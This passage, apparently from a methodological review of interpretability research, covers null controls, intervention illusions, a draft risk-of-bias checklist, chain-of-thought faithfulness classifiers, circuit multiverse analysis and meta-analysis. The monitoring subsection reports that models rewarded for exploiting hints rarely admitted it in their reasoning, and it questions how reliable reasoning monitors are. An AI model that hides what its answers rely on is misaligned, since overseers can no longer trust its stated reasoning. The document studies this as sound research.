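With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or just under 0.05, so the test need not take much computation. One experiment used BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, and 1,000 film reviews. A probe for positive or negative sentiment did much better than guessing in every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from 100 random ones in any layer. When the probe's task was to identify parts of speech, the test could distinguish only the middle layers of the trained network from those of the random ones.

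In this test, the probe's accuracy was no evidence that training had taught BERT to represent sentiment. This doesn't mean that BERT contains no information about sentiment. A random network scrambles the words of a review without erasing them, and words like "terrible" still indicate sentiment. Researchers who compare a probe only with guessing mistake information that was already in the input for something the model computed.

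The choice of null control determines which question researchers answer. Shuffled labels show how much a probe can learn by itself, while random weights show how much it can decode from an untrained network. In an experiment with a small Pythia model, the null networks kept the trained representations of individual words and randomized only the layers above them. A probe for the latitude and longitude of named places explained about 45% of the variation before the first layer. This fell to about 38% after the random layers. The probe explained clearly more than that after the trained layers, so they had contributed something, but most of the geographic information was already in the word representations.

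The deeper problem, according to *The Dead Salmons*, is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same network equally well. Null controls cannot solve this, because each explanation would easily fit that network better than a random one. In the group composition dispute, for example, networks that could not have been using cosets also passed the interventions. Reviewers should therefore look for a second kind of control, a network in which a rival explanation is known to be true.

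### When an intervention creates the effect

Interventions can also mislead, although they are supposed to provide stronger evidence than probes. Researchers often patch a component's activations along only one direction, because the component may carry several kinds of information at once. If the output changes as predicted, they conclude that the direction carries the information in question. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this conclusion can be wrong.

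Their simplest example is a network that copies its input, x, to its output through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, output = 2h₂ + h₃

The first unit contains x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third does any work. Now suppose researchers patch in activations from another input, x′, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The patch adds (x′ − x)/2 to each of them, so the output becomes

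2 × (x′ − x)/2 + x = x′.

With x = 2 and x′ = 6, for instance, the hidden units go from (2, 0, 2) to (4, 2, 2) and the output goes from 2 to 6. The patch works perfectly, but only by taking information from a unit the network ignores and using it to switch on a normally dormant pathway. The researchers would wrongly conclude that the network stores its input in the first two units. They could discover the mistake by patching each unit alone, which would not change the output.

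Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small when the model had to work out who received the drink. Patching one direction in a middle layer changed the model's answers substantially, although patching the whole layer did not. Most of the effect vanished when they removed the part of the direction that could not influence the output. They found similar cases when they studied how facts are recalled. They did not reject the method altogether, and identified a direction elsewhere in GPT-2 small that passed their checks, where earlier work on the circuit suggested it should be.

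In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. A check based on that definition would therefore reject good explanations along with bad ones. They attributed the illusions in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

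The three-unit example is simple arithmetic, so the disagreement is over how often the problem occurs in practice and whether the proposed check can detect it reliably. Reviewers could rate a result as unclear if the researchers only patched a direction, and as high risk if the effect depends on a pathway that ordinary inputs do not use. This would be fairer than rating every study of this kind as high risk, which is too harsh. The rating also depends on the claim, because a normally dormant pathway matters to someone who wants to know how the model usually works but may not matter to an engineer who only wants to change its behaviour.

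Interventions can also make an important component appear unimportant, because another part of the network may take over its function when researchers ablate it. Lee and colleagues describe a third problem. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, so an effect on the target behaviour does not show that the feature is specific to it.

### A draft instrument for interpretability

The following draft draws on the published instruments and the disputes above. It is not an established tool, and nobody has tested it.

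| Domain | Signalling questions | High risk if |
|---|---|---|
| Null controls | Did the researchers apply the method where there was nothing to find, or where a rival explanation was true? Could that control have exposed a useless method? | There was no such control, or the method did about as well in it |
| Fit of the measure to the claim | Is the claim about information, cause, faithfulness or usefulness? Does the measure test that kind of claim? | The evidence is for a different kind of claim, such as probe accuracy for a causal one |
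| Validity of interventions | Did the altered activations stay within their normal range? Does the effect use a pathway that is active on ordinary inputs? | The effect depends on abnormal activations or a dormant pathway |
| Choice of examples | Did a rule or random draw decide which examples to use? Were the test examples separate from those used to build the explanation? | Hand-picked examples are the main evidence, or test data leaked |
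| Seeds and settings | Did the researchers repeat the work over several training runs and reasonable settings? | They used one run or setting, and others plausibly differ |
| Selective reporting | Is there a dated plan, or a full list of what the researchers tried? | Results that they planned or evidently obtained are missing |
| Independence of evaluators | Has anyone tested the claim who did not invent the method or sell the model? | Only the inventors or the company have tested it |

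Reviewers would assess one result at a time, rating the risk of bias in each domain as low, high or unclear. If the researchers altered nothing inside the model, the domain on interventions would not apply.

The domain on examples covers more than deliberate cherry-picking. Leavitt and Morcos describe a neuron that responds to images of random static. A program that searches for the neuron's ideal image may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate the neuron. Showing only that square would mislead readers, even though nobody cherry-picked it. Lan and colleagues recommend evaluating on random samples or the whole dataset and reporting failures too.

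Some domains have better support than others. Experiments have shown that null controls and the design of interventions can reverse a conclusion, and the next section examines how much settings matter. The case for independence is weaker, because inventors may run their own method better than others do. Reviewers should treat a high risk rating in this domain as a reason to look for outside tests. Hooijmans and colleagues similarly acknowledged that every item in their own instrument had a theoretical justification but not all had empirical support.

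The draft leaves out three of Rezaee's domains: baseline adequacy, information parity and budget parity. They concern whether a comparison between two systems is fair, whereas the draft is mainly for claims about what happens inside one model. Reviewers whose protocol compares an interpretability method with a rival should add all three.

### Applying the draft to the attention papers

Two of the main experiments in the attention dispute provide a quick trial of risk-of-bias ratings. Jain and Wallace searched for very different attention weights that leave a prediction unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that learned attention weights help a simpler model more than an adversary's weights do. The ratings concern one claim, about whether the weights show what the original classifier relied on.

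| Domain | Jain and Wallace: alternative weights | Wiegreffe and Pinter: simpler model |
|---|---|---|
| Null controls | High: no check that each classifier needed attention at all | Low: dropped datasets where uniform weights did almost as well |
| Fit of the measure to the claim | High: other weights that would work do not show that the model ignored its own | High: helping another model does not show what the first one used |
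| Validity of interventions | High: inserted weights that belonged to no trained model | Low, except on Diabetes, where the adversary was a poor classifier |
| Choice of examples | Low: many datasets, searched text by text | Low: a stated rule for dropping datasets |
| Seeds and settings | High: no baseline for variation between training runs | Unclear: eight runs of the original models, but no spread for this test |
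| Selective reporting | Unclear: no dated plan | Unclear: no dated plan |
| Independence of evaluators | Low: neither invented nor sold the method | Low: neither invented nor sold the method |

If the overall rating follows the weakest domain, both results are at high risk, and the individual domains show more about how they differ. Wiegreffe and Pinter fixed most of the flaws in the earlier experiment, so their result is the more trustworthy finding about attention weights. But both experiments have the same problem with fit, and neither could show whether the classifier had relied on the highlighted words. Readers in 2019 could have seen from the row on fit that they needed a different kind of experiment, such as erasing hidden states or training a classifier on a known clue. Two other teams published such experiments that year.

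A single rater made these ratings with the benefit of hindsight. Another rater might reasonably rate the first entry under null controls "unclear", because the attention weights on the Diabetes data turned out to matter, which provided an accidental check that the search could fail.

### Whether a checklist gives a false sense of rigour

Lan and colleagues want the field to develop auditing guidelines, but they warn that passing a checklist can make a study look more rigorous than it is. Evidence from medicine suggests this concern is justified.

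If a tool measures a real property of a study, different people using it should reach similar judgements. In *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, two outside reviewers re-rated 109 physiotherapy trials from 17 Cochrane reviews with the original Cochrane tool, without seeing the published ratings. Their overall judgements agreed with the published ones little more often than expected by chance (Cohen's κ = 0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement). RoB 2 was meant to be more reliable, but D'Souza and colleagues cite a study by Minozzi and colleagues in which four people applied it to results from 70 trials and their agreement was only 0.16.

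Some teams agree much more closely. Hooijmans and colleagues found κ values between 0.59 and 1 for six of their ten items. They could not calculate κ for the other four, because the animal studies reported so little that the raters marked every study "unclear". The two reviewers of health programmes run through professional sports clubs reached 0.91 with RoB 2. The most likely explanation is that people who work together develop shared conventions for difficult cases that outsiders do not know. High agreement within a team is therefore weak evidence that another team would give the same ratings.

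Raters seem to agree more when they have a specific fact to look for. In the physiotherapy study, agreement was highest (0.62) on how researchers had generated the random sequence and lowest (−0.04) on the catch-all category of "other bias". A question such as "does the paper report the method's score on a randomised network?" should therefore produce more agreement than "were the controls adequate?". Minozzi and colleagues found in a follow-up that written guidance for the particular review also improved agreement, though to no more than 0.42. D'Souza and colleagues wrote such guidance as they went along and considered it critically important.

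Reviewers also misuse the instruments. D'Souza and colleagues cite an analysis of 267 non-Cochrane reviews, about 82% of which wrongly gave a whole study one RoB 2 rating instead of rating each result. Reviewers would probably misuse an interpretability instrument in the same way, because rating every experiment in a long paper is tedious.

Authors can also tailor their studies to a checklist. Once reviewers expect a randomised network, researchers can add one on a task where any method would pass. The noise maps of Binder and colleagues show that a pass can mean little. The draft therefore includes a question about whether the control could have failed, although this takes more judgement and raters will probably agree on it less. The questions raters agree on most are also the easiest to satisfy superficially, and this may be unavoidable.

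The poor agreement is a strong argument against publishing a single grade for each study or excluding studies based on that grade. It is a weaker argument against using the instruments. Without an instrument, reviewers would still judge the studies, but readers would not learn their reasons or find out that two experts disagreed. If reviewers publish their answer to every question with a supporting passage, a reader who disagrees with an answer can change it and see whether the conclusion changes.

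Agreement between raters would not show that their ratings are right, since both can make the same mistake. Interpretability researchers could test the ratings by having raters judge a random sample of published results before anyone tries to replicate them, then checking whether the results rated high-risk fail to replicate more often than the others.

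## How results change with the measure and the analyst's settings

Two studies at low risk of bias can still disagree because they used different measures or settings. Research on chains of thought (the reasoning a language model writes before its answer) shows how much the measure matters, and research on circuits shows how much the settings do.

### Three classifiers and the same reasoning

A common test of whether a chain of thought is faithful is to ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should acknowledge that influence. Researchers have to decide what counts as an acknowledgement.

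Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which one of 12 open-weight models had switched its answer to the one suggested by a hint, and ran three classifiers on all of them. The first searched the reasoning for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second, a pipeline, used the same patterns but had three language models vote on any case without a match. The third was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The pattern search rated 74.4% of the cases faithful, the pipeline 82.6% and Sonnet 69.7%.

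The 74.4% is the least certain of these figures. Young also gives the pattern search's rates for each type of hint, and their weighted average is about 82%, so at least one published table must contain an error. The figures for the pipeline and Sonnet are consistent across tables.

The overall rates hide much larger differences between types of hint:

| Type of hint | Pipeline | Sonnet | Cohen's κ |
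|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (an authority suggests the answer) | 97% | 54% | 0.06 |
| Consistency (the model supposedly gave this answer before) | 69% | 36% | 0.11 |
| Metadata (data attached to the question contains the answer) | 60% | 70% | 0.36 |
| Grader (the scoring system gives the answer away) | 81% | 78% | 0.42 |
| Unethical information | 88% | 79% | 0.35 |

*Share of cases rated faithful, from Young.*

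Young attributes most of the disagreement to the difference between mentioning a hint and acknowledging that the answer depends on it. In a typical sycophancy case, the model writes that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and reports that its analysis also gives B. The pipeline rates this faithful because the text mentions the professor, while Sonnet rates it unfaithful because the text presents the suggestion as incidental and the analysis as the real reason.

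Young considers both readings defensible. Dependence seems closer to what most people mean by faithfulness, though, because the model had given a different answer without the hint. The statement that it reached B independently is therefore probably false, even if the output mentions the professor. But the hint may not have been responsible in every case, because almost any added text can change a model's answer.

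Sonnet was sometimes more lenient than the pipeline. With metadata hints, it accepted 297 cases that the pipeline rejected and rejected 151 that the pipeline accepted. It sometimes counted a vague phrase such as "expected format" as an implicit reference to the metadata, a kind of reference that the text patterns could not match.

The choice of classifier also changed which models ranked highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 under the pipeline (98.9%) and seventh under Sonnet (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.67 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.90). Both classifiers ranked the same model last, so a reader could trust that result more than the order near the top.

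### What Cohen's κ hides

The κ of 0.06 for sycophancy hints looks like almost complete disagreement. The published counts tell a different story:

| | Sonnet: faithful | Sonnet: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: faithful | 1,095 | 883 |
| Pipeline: unfaithful | 2 | 54 |

The classifiers agreed on 1,095 + 54 of the 2,034 cases, so the observed agreement pₒ is 0.565. The pipeline rated 97.2% of the cases faithful and Sonnet 53.9%. If their judgements were unrelated, the agreement expected by chance would be

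pₑ = 0.972 × 0.539 + 0.028 × 0.461 = 0.537,

which gives

κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06.

But κ could not have been much higher, because the pipeline accepted 1,978 cases and Sonnet only 1,097. Even if the pipeline had accepted every case that Sonnet accepted, they would have disagreed on 881 cases and κ would have been only 0.064. The two classifiers rarely differed on which cases were better, but Sonnet applied a much stricter standard.

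With consistency hints, κ was slightly higher, at 0.11, but the conflict was more serious. The same calculation gives a maximum κ of about 0.40, and there were 52 cases that only Sonnet accepted and 267 that only the pipeline accepted. Reviewers who compared only the κ values would wrongly conclude that the conflict was less serious with consistency hints, so they should extract the full table of counts whenever a study provides it.

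### The 39% reported for DeepSeek-R1

Young reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time. For the same model, Young's pipeline gave 94.8% and Sonnet gave 74.8%. Young writes that these figures do not contradict each other because they measure different constructs.

The evidence supports only part of that explanation. The 20 points between 94.8% and 74.8% must come from the classifier, because nothing else changed. The remaining 36 points are harder to explain, because Chen and colleagues also used a classifier based on Sonnet. Their prompts and model version differed from Young's, and either could account for some of the gap. Reviewers could test how much the judging instructions matter by applying Chen and colleagues' instructions to the reasoning that Young published.

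Reviewers would also need to check the 39% in the original paper, because Young's article on classifiers describes it as a rate for sycophantic hints, while a companion study, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), describes it as a rate for hints in general.

*Lie to Me* reports Sonnet's ratings, which range from 39.7% to 89.9% across the 12 models, and names sycophancy as one of the two types of hint that models acknowledge least. The pipeline's ratings would have supported the opposite conclusion, since they put sycophancy hints as the most often acknowledged of the five types in the table above. Results also depend on which text is searched. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers are usually shorter and leave out a lot, so the gap alone doesn't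 establish suppression.

### Measures that do not rely on acknowledgement

Researchers can also test whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning, without checking what the reasoning mentions. The results of these tests sometimes differ from the judges' verdicts and from one another.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) compared two models on cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Four language models judged how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and rated Qwen3-8B 89.4% faithful and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B 54.3%. One of the paper's own metrics, which measures how much the answer changes when the model can no longer attend to its reasoning, ranked the two models in the opposite order.

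Jia and colleagues concluded that this metric was unreliable and preferred others that matched the judges. But a model can admit to using a hint and still barely need its written reasoning to answer, so the judges and the metric may each have correctly measured a different property. The comparison is also a weak test, because a metric unrelated to faithfulness would still put two models in the expected order half the time.

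Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained models to improve on one faithfulness metric and checked whether they also improved on others. Four of the metrics alter the chain of thought, for example by cutting it short or inserting a mistake. Training on one of these four improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second. Both counts are above the 36 expected if each improvement had a 50% chance, but far below what interchangeable measures would produce. The team left out hint-based tests because their results depend on how researchers identify an acknowledgement.

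### What this means for monitoring

Some safety arguments assume that anyone reading a model's reasoning will notice if the model relies on something it should not. The relevant measure for such an argument depends on what the monitor reading the reasoning has to do. If it only has to flag a suspicious cue for a person, the reasoning just needs to mention the cue, and the pipeline's 97% for sycophancy hints is encouraging. Sonnet's 54% is more relevant if the monitor has to establish why the model gave its answer, and in that case it would get the wrong reason almost half the time.

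A developer who quotes a faithfulness rate without the judging instructions leaves out something that could determine the result. Young recommends publishing the instructions in full, using at least two classifiers and reporting the range. This is inexpensive, since Sonnet's judgements on all 10,276 cases cost $48.99.

But none of these rates is enough for a safety argument. Young studied only cases in which the hint had worked, so the rates don't measure false alarms. A monitor that flags every mention of a hint would also flag models that noticed the hint and rightly ignored it. No humans labelled the cases, so nobody knows which classifier is closest to careful human judgement.

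The rates may also not apply to the behaviour that most worries safety teams. According to *Lie to Me*, Chen and colleagues found that when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Relying on a high rate from ordinary hints would be risky in that situation.

### How ablation settings change a circuit's score

Circuit researchers have had a similar problem for years, because a circuit's sufficiency score depends on how they ablate the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used exactly the same method.

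Miller and colleagues then rescored the circuit that Wang and colleagues had proposed for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, which originally scored 87%. The score measures how much more strongly the circuit predicts the right name ("Mary") than the wrong one ("John"), as a percentage of the same difference in the full model. Miller and colleagues varied three choices: whether to ablate whole components or single connections, whether to replace activations with averages or with values from another prompt, and whether to do this at every word or only at those specified in the circuit. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning that the difference was larger in the circuit than in the full model. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit predicted the wrong name more strongly.

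The result also depends on whether the analyst averages the scores before or after converting them to percentages. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 points on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit does so by 3 and 1. Averaging the points first gives 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average about 138%.

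Some of these choices change the question a study answers. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program, so its algorithm was already known. The model calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about each character's position, which is the same for every input. That connection counts as part of the circuit if researchers replace its activations with zeros, which breaks the model, but not if they replace them with activations from another input, which changes nothing. Reviewers would have to decide in their protocol whether keeping track of positions is part of the task.

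### Multiverse analysis

Miller and colleagues varied a few settings on known circuits. A multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of settings and reports the spread of results. For instance, researchers with two ways to ablate, three metrics and four prompt sets would run all 24 combinations. Changing one setting at a time would miss settings that matter only in combination with others. Psychologists developed multiverse analysis in the 2010s, after showing that undisclosed choices in an analysis could make almost any hypothesis look significant.

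The share of analyses that support a claim depends on which settings analysts choose to include, so it isn't the probability that the claim is true. Adding several near-copies of one method, for example, would increase that method's influence on the share.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applied the method to circuits in a preregistered study. The European Union's AI Act motivated the study because it requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic. If a provider based this documentation on a circuit, a second analyst with the same model and software should reach a compatible conclusion.

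The study used GPT-2 small and indirect object identification again. Mahale varied seven settings, including the search method, the type of ablation, the metric and the random seed, taking every option from a published implementation. One search method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations, or specifications. The same code turned each resulting circuit into a claim about where the behaviour mainly happens (early, middle or late layers) and how many components take part (sparse, moderate or distributed).

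Only 7,561 specifications produced a claim. In the rest, no circuit met the preregistered threshold. For one of the four metrics, 13 of 3,960 specifications produced no claim, compared with 63% to 78% for each of the other three. That one metric therefore accounts for 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%.

### The flip rate

Mahale's main outcome is the flip rate, the probability that two specifications picked at random give different claims:

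F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of specifications that produced a claim, n_c is the number that produced claim c, and the sum covers all claims. Suppose ten specifications produce "early" five times, "late" three times and "middle" twice. The sum is 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28, and N(N − 1) is 90, so F = 1 − 28/90, or about 69%.

In the study, F was 73.2% (95% confidence interval 72.5% to 73.8%). With nine claims, F can be at most about 89%, which happens when all nine are equally common. The most common claim, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the specifications, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%. Mahale had proposed three standards for deciding whether a claim is fit for official documentation, and even the most lenient requires at least 80% of specifications to support the claim.

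An obvious remedy is for everyone to agree on a setting. Mahale calculated the flip rate among specifications that share one:

| Held fixed | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Search method | 70.2% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |

*Flip rates from Mahale.*

Standardising the metric helps more than standardising any other setting, but most pairs still disagree. Circuit size makes a far bigger difference, although Mahale did not include it among the seven settings because the threshold rule determines it. The circuits contained between 10 and 10,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. Mahale's breakdown by size suggests that the most common claim came mainly from very large circuits and the second most common mainly from very small ones. Mahale describes these two claims as contradictory,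 and as formally stated they are, but an analyst who kept 10 connections and another who kept 10,000 were hardly trying to give the same description.

The 73.2% figure therefore overstates how much competent analysts would disagree if they had chosen the same circuit size. The 27.5% figure probably understates it, because the comparison includes circuits with 5,000 or more connections, which all produced the same claim. Among smaller circuits of equal size, the flip rate was between 34% and 58%.

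Mahale also compared the discovered circuits with random sets of connections. With size held fixed, the discovered circuits had a flip rate of 27.5% and the random ones 42.3%. The search methods were therefore finding something real about the model, though not enough to make their claims dependable. Across all sizes together, the random circuits seemed more consistent than the discovered ones, with a flip rate of 67.7%, but only because a random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component and can produce only one claim.

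The study covers one small model and one task. Mahale had preregistered a replication on Pythia-160m but had not run it when the paper came out in August 2026. Nobody knows whether the flip rate would be higher or lower in a large current model. A flip rate of zero should not be a goal in itself, because regulators could achieve it by prescribing every setting, and analysts would then agree even if those settings gave the wrong answer.

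### Unstable circuits and circuits that are not unique

More data should help if circuits vary because the search is noisy, but no amount of data will help if they vary because several explanations fit the model equally well.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the instability of circuits by resampling each dataset 100 times, allowing items to repeat, and searching for a circuit each time. They compared the circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The mean index was 0.561 across three models and three tasks. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

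Circuits were more similar across new datasets from the same source (an index of 0.790) than across resamples. A resample leaves out roughly a third of the original items, which may explain part of the difference. The lower figure for resamples could therefore exaggerate how much circuits would vary between full new datasets.

Changing the settings had larger effects. On a task about comparing years, two changes to the search in a small Llama model reduced the index to 0.086. The two circuits had 10 and 28 connections, with only three in common. Circuits of those sizes could not have scored above 0.36, so size also accounts for some of this result. Both circuits still matched the full model's answers about 80% of the time. The team's results for indirect object identification in the same model are less informative because the circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs,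 and circuits that do not work can be expected to differ from one another.

Méloux and colleagues note that instability is consistent with non-uniqueness but does not prove it. To prove it, researchers need networks small enough to check every possibility. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained such a network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logical operations such as AND and OR. None of the networks in their main experiments had only one interpretation.

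Few functions are as easy to explain in many ways as one with two binary inputs, so these numbers do not carry over to language models. Training networks on more logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. But the number rose steeply with the size of the network, and the last few layers of a larger network that recognised handwritten digits contained 3,209 valid circuits. The result still shows that a perfect score on the usual tests is no evidence that an explanation is the only one.

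### Whether different circuits describe one mechanism

A critic could accept these results but deny that they matter. If a network has several routes for the same information, two searches may keep different routes and still describe the same computation, and the flip rate would then measure which route a search happened to keep.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) provide good evidence of this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They had five Pythia models copy a word that had appeared earlier in a random sequence, varied only how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits. In the largest model, circuits for different word frequencies had a mean Jaccard index of 0.37. Some connections appeared in the circuits for only one frequency. Adding them to a shared core improved accuracy on other frequencies 97% as much as on that one, so they were less specialised than they seemed.

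The team also copied internal activations from prompts with rare words into prompts with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests detected separate mechanisms in the six networks where ablation had already shown that the rules used different components.

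Mahale anticipated the objection and compared which test examples each circuit got right. Agreement between circuits was 60%, but κ was only 0.015, so knowing which examples one circuit got right barely helped predict which ones another would. Mahale concluded that the circuits are not interchangeable.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because a low κ can simply mean that two circuits make different occasional mistakes. The circuits in the four larger Pythia models were right on about 88% to 96% of examples. Two circuits with those accuracies and unrelated errors would agree on 79% to 92% of examples, and Bayat Makou and colleagues reported agreement of 78% to 93%. Their κ was therefore probably close to zero too, although their circuits passed much more direct tests of doing the same thing. Mahale also does not state that every circuit was tested on the same prompts, and if they were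 not, the comparison would mean little.

The Pythia study does not refute Mahale either. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and changed the input words, while Mahale changed the method. The choice of method greatly affects the results. At the same circuit size, a faster method from the family that Mahale used recovered only 2% to 15% of the four larger models' accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for the slower method. Mahale's smallest circuits were right only about half the time. Many of the conflicting claims may therefore come from circuits that do not describe any mechanism well.

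The critic is probably right that different circuits are poor evidence of different mechanisms. But if one analysis puts a behaviour in the early layers and an equally defensible one puts it in the late layers, neither circuit is a sound basis for saying where the mechanism is, even if both are partial views of the same one. The connections that most searches find are a better basis. In the four larger Pythia models, connections found under at least three of the five word conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the full circuits added to the universal core.

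### Detecting these differences in a review

Reviewers can detect many of these conflicts by extracting more than each study's main result. For a study of reasoning, they need the exact instructions to the judge, the text the judge read and the counts used to calculate any agreement statistic. For a circuit study, they need the search method, the ablation, the metric, the circuit's size and its accuracy on the task. If studies with conflicting results consistently differ in one of these details, reviewers have a likely explanation to test. Heterogeneity statistics can show that results vary more than chance would explain, but reviewers need these details to identify the cause.

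The best test is to rescore the original outputs with a single measure. If the 39% and 75% figures become similar under the same judging instructions, the difference came from measurement. If they still differ, the difference probably came from the models or prompts. People should also label a random sample of cases where the classifiers disagree.

For circuits, reviewers could run a small multiverse analysis on the few studies that matter most to the decision. Their protocol should specify the settings and a rule for excluding circuits that fail at the task. They should also report results separately by circuit size, because the result of Mahale's comparison with random circuits reversed once size was held fixed. When neither code nor outputs have been released, reviewers can only record that the result comes from one specification and that nobody knows how many others would give the same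 result.

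## Pooling results and explaining heterogeneity

Studies that use the same measure and settings will still get different results, because they test different models on different data. Medical reviewers deal with this through meta-analysis, which combines results statistically and estimates their heterogeneity, the variation beyond what chance would explain. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, warn reviewers not to start with meta-analysis, because an average can be very misleading if they have not first dealt with the review question, the eligibility rules and the risk of bias.

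### Averages, heterogeneity and prediction

Reviewers first express each study's result as an effect size, a number on a scale that all the studies share. In a review of refusal research, the effect size could be how many more percentage points the refusal rate falls when researchers ablate the proposed component than when they ablate a random one. Each effect size yᵢ has a standard error sᵢ.

The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average, M, in which each study's weight is the inverse of its squared standard error:

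wᵢ = 1 / sᵢ²

M = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ

SE(M) = 1 / √Σwᵢ

In a fixed-effect meta-analysis, a study with half the standard error of another counts four times as much. The confidence interval normally relies on the assumption that every study estimates the same true value. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, accept that assumption for sound measurements of a physical constant, but seldom for biomedical or social research. It is no more plausible for studies of neural networks with different architectures and training data.

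Cochran's Q measures how far the results are from their average, relative to their standard errors:

Q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − M)²

With k studies and no heterogeneity, Q would be about k − 1. I² expresses the excess as a percentage:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q, or zero if this is negative

I² estimates what share of the variation between results comes from heterogeneity and not from sampling error. It does not measure how much the true effects differ. That is the job of τ, the standard deviation of the true effects, which has the same units as the effects themselves. (It has nothing to do with Kendall's τ, the measure of agreement between rankings, which appears below as "the correlation".) A common estimate, by DerSimonian and Laird, is

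τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ² / Σwᵢ), or zero if this is negative.

A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that the true effects vary around an average, usually in a normal distribution. It weights each study by 1 / (sᵢ² + τ²), so the weights become more equal as τ grows.

The confidence interval around a random-effects average covers only the uncertainty about the average. Higgins and colleagues illustrate this with eight real trials that showed no heterogeneity and 80 invented studies whose effects varied greatly in size and direction. Both sets gave exactly the same average and standard error. To make the difference visible, Higgins and colleagues proposed a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new, similar study should fall:

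M ± t × √(τ² + SE(M)²)

For a 95% interval, t is the 97.5th percentile of a t-distribution. Higgins and colleagues used k − 2 degrees of freedom, while Deeks and colleagues use k − 1, which makes the interval slightly narrower.

### Seven classifiers from the attention dispute

Jain and Wallace published enough detail for a worked example. The effect size is the average correlation between attention and gradients in a BiLSTM classifier. They report it separately for the two classes in each dataset, and the table uses the class labelled 0, such as negative film reviews. Dividing the standard deviation across texts by the square root of the number of test texts gives an approximate standard error.

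| Dataset | Test texts | Mean correlation | Standard deviation | Standard error | Fixed-effect weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 863 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.0071 | 1.5% |
| IMDb | 2,184 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.0015 | 34.3% |
| ADR Tweets | 3,636 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.0028 | 9.7% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 151 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.0122 | 0.5% |
| AG News | 1,900 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.0025 | 12.1% |
| Diabetes | 1,295 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.0017 | 27.7% |
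| Anemia | 460 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.0023 | 14.2% |

*Means, standard deviations and numbers of texts from Jain and Wallace; the last two columns follow from them.*

All seven results come from one paper, so this is an illustration of the arithmetic and not a review of the evidence on attention.

The fixed-effect average is 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.416 to 0.419. Q is about 2,900, whereas chance alone would give about 6, and I² is 99.8%. The narrow confidence interval is therefore meaningless for BiLSTM classifiers in general. Only two of the seven results, those for AG News and Anemia, are within 0.01 of that interval.

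The estimate of τ depends heavily on the method. DerSimonian and Laird's formula gives 0.05, but the ordinary standard deviation of the seven means is 0.13, and subtracting the sampling error hardly changes it. The estimates differ because 20 Newsgroups accounts for about 81% of the unweighted variance but has only 0.5% of the weight in Q, the statistic that formula starts from.

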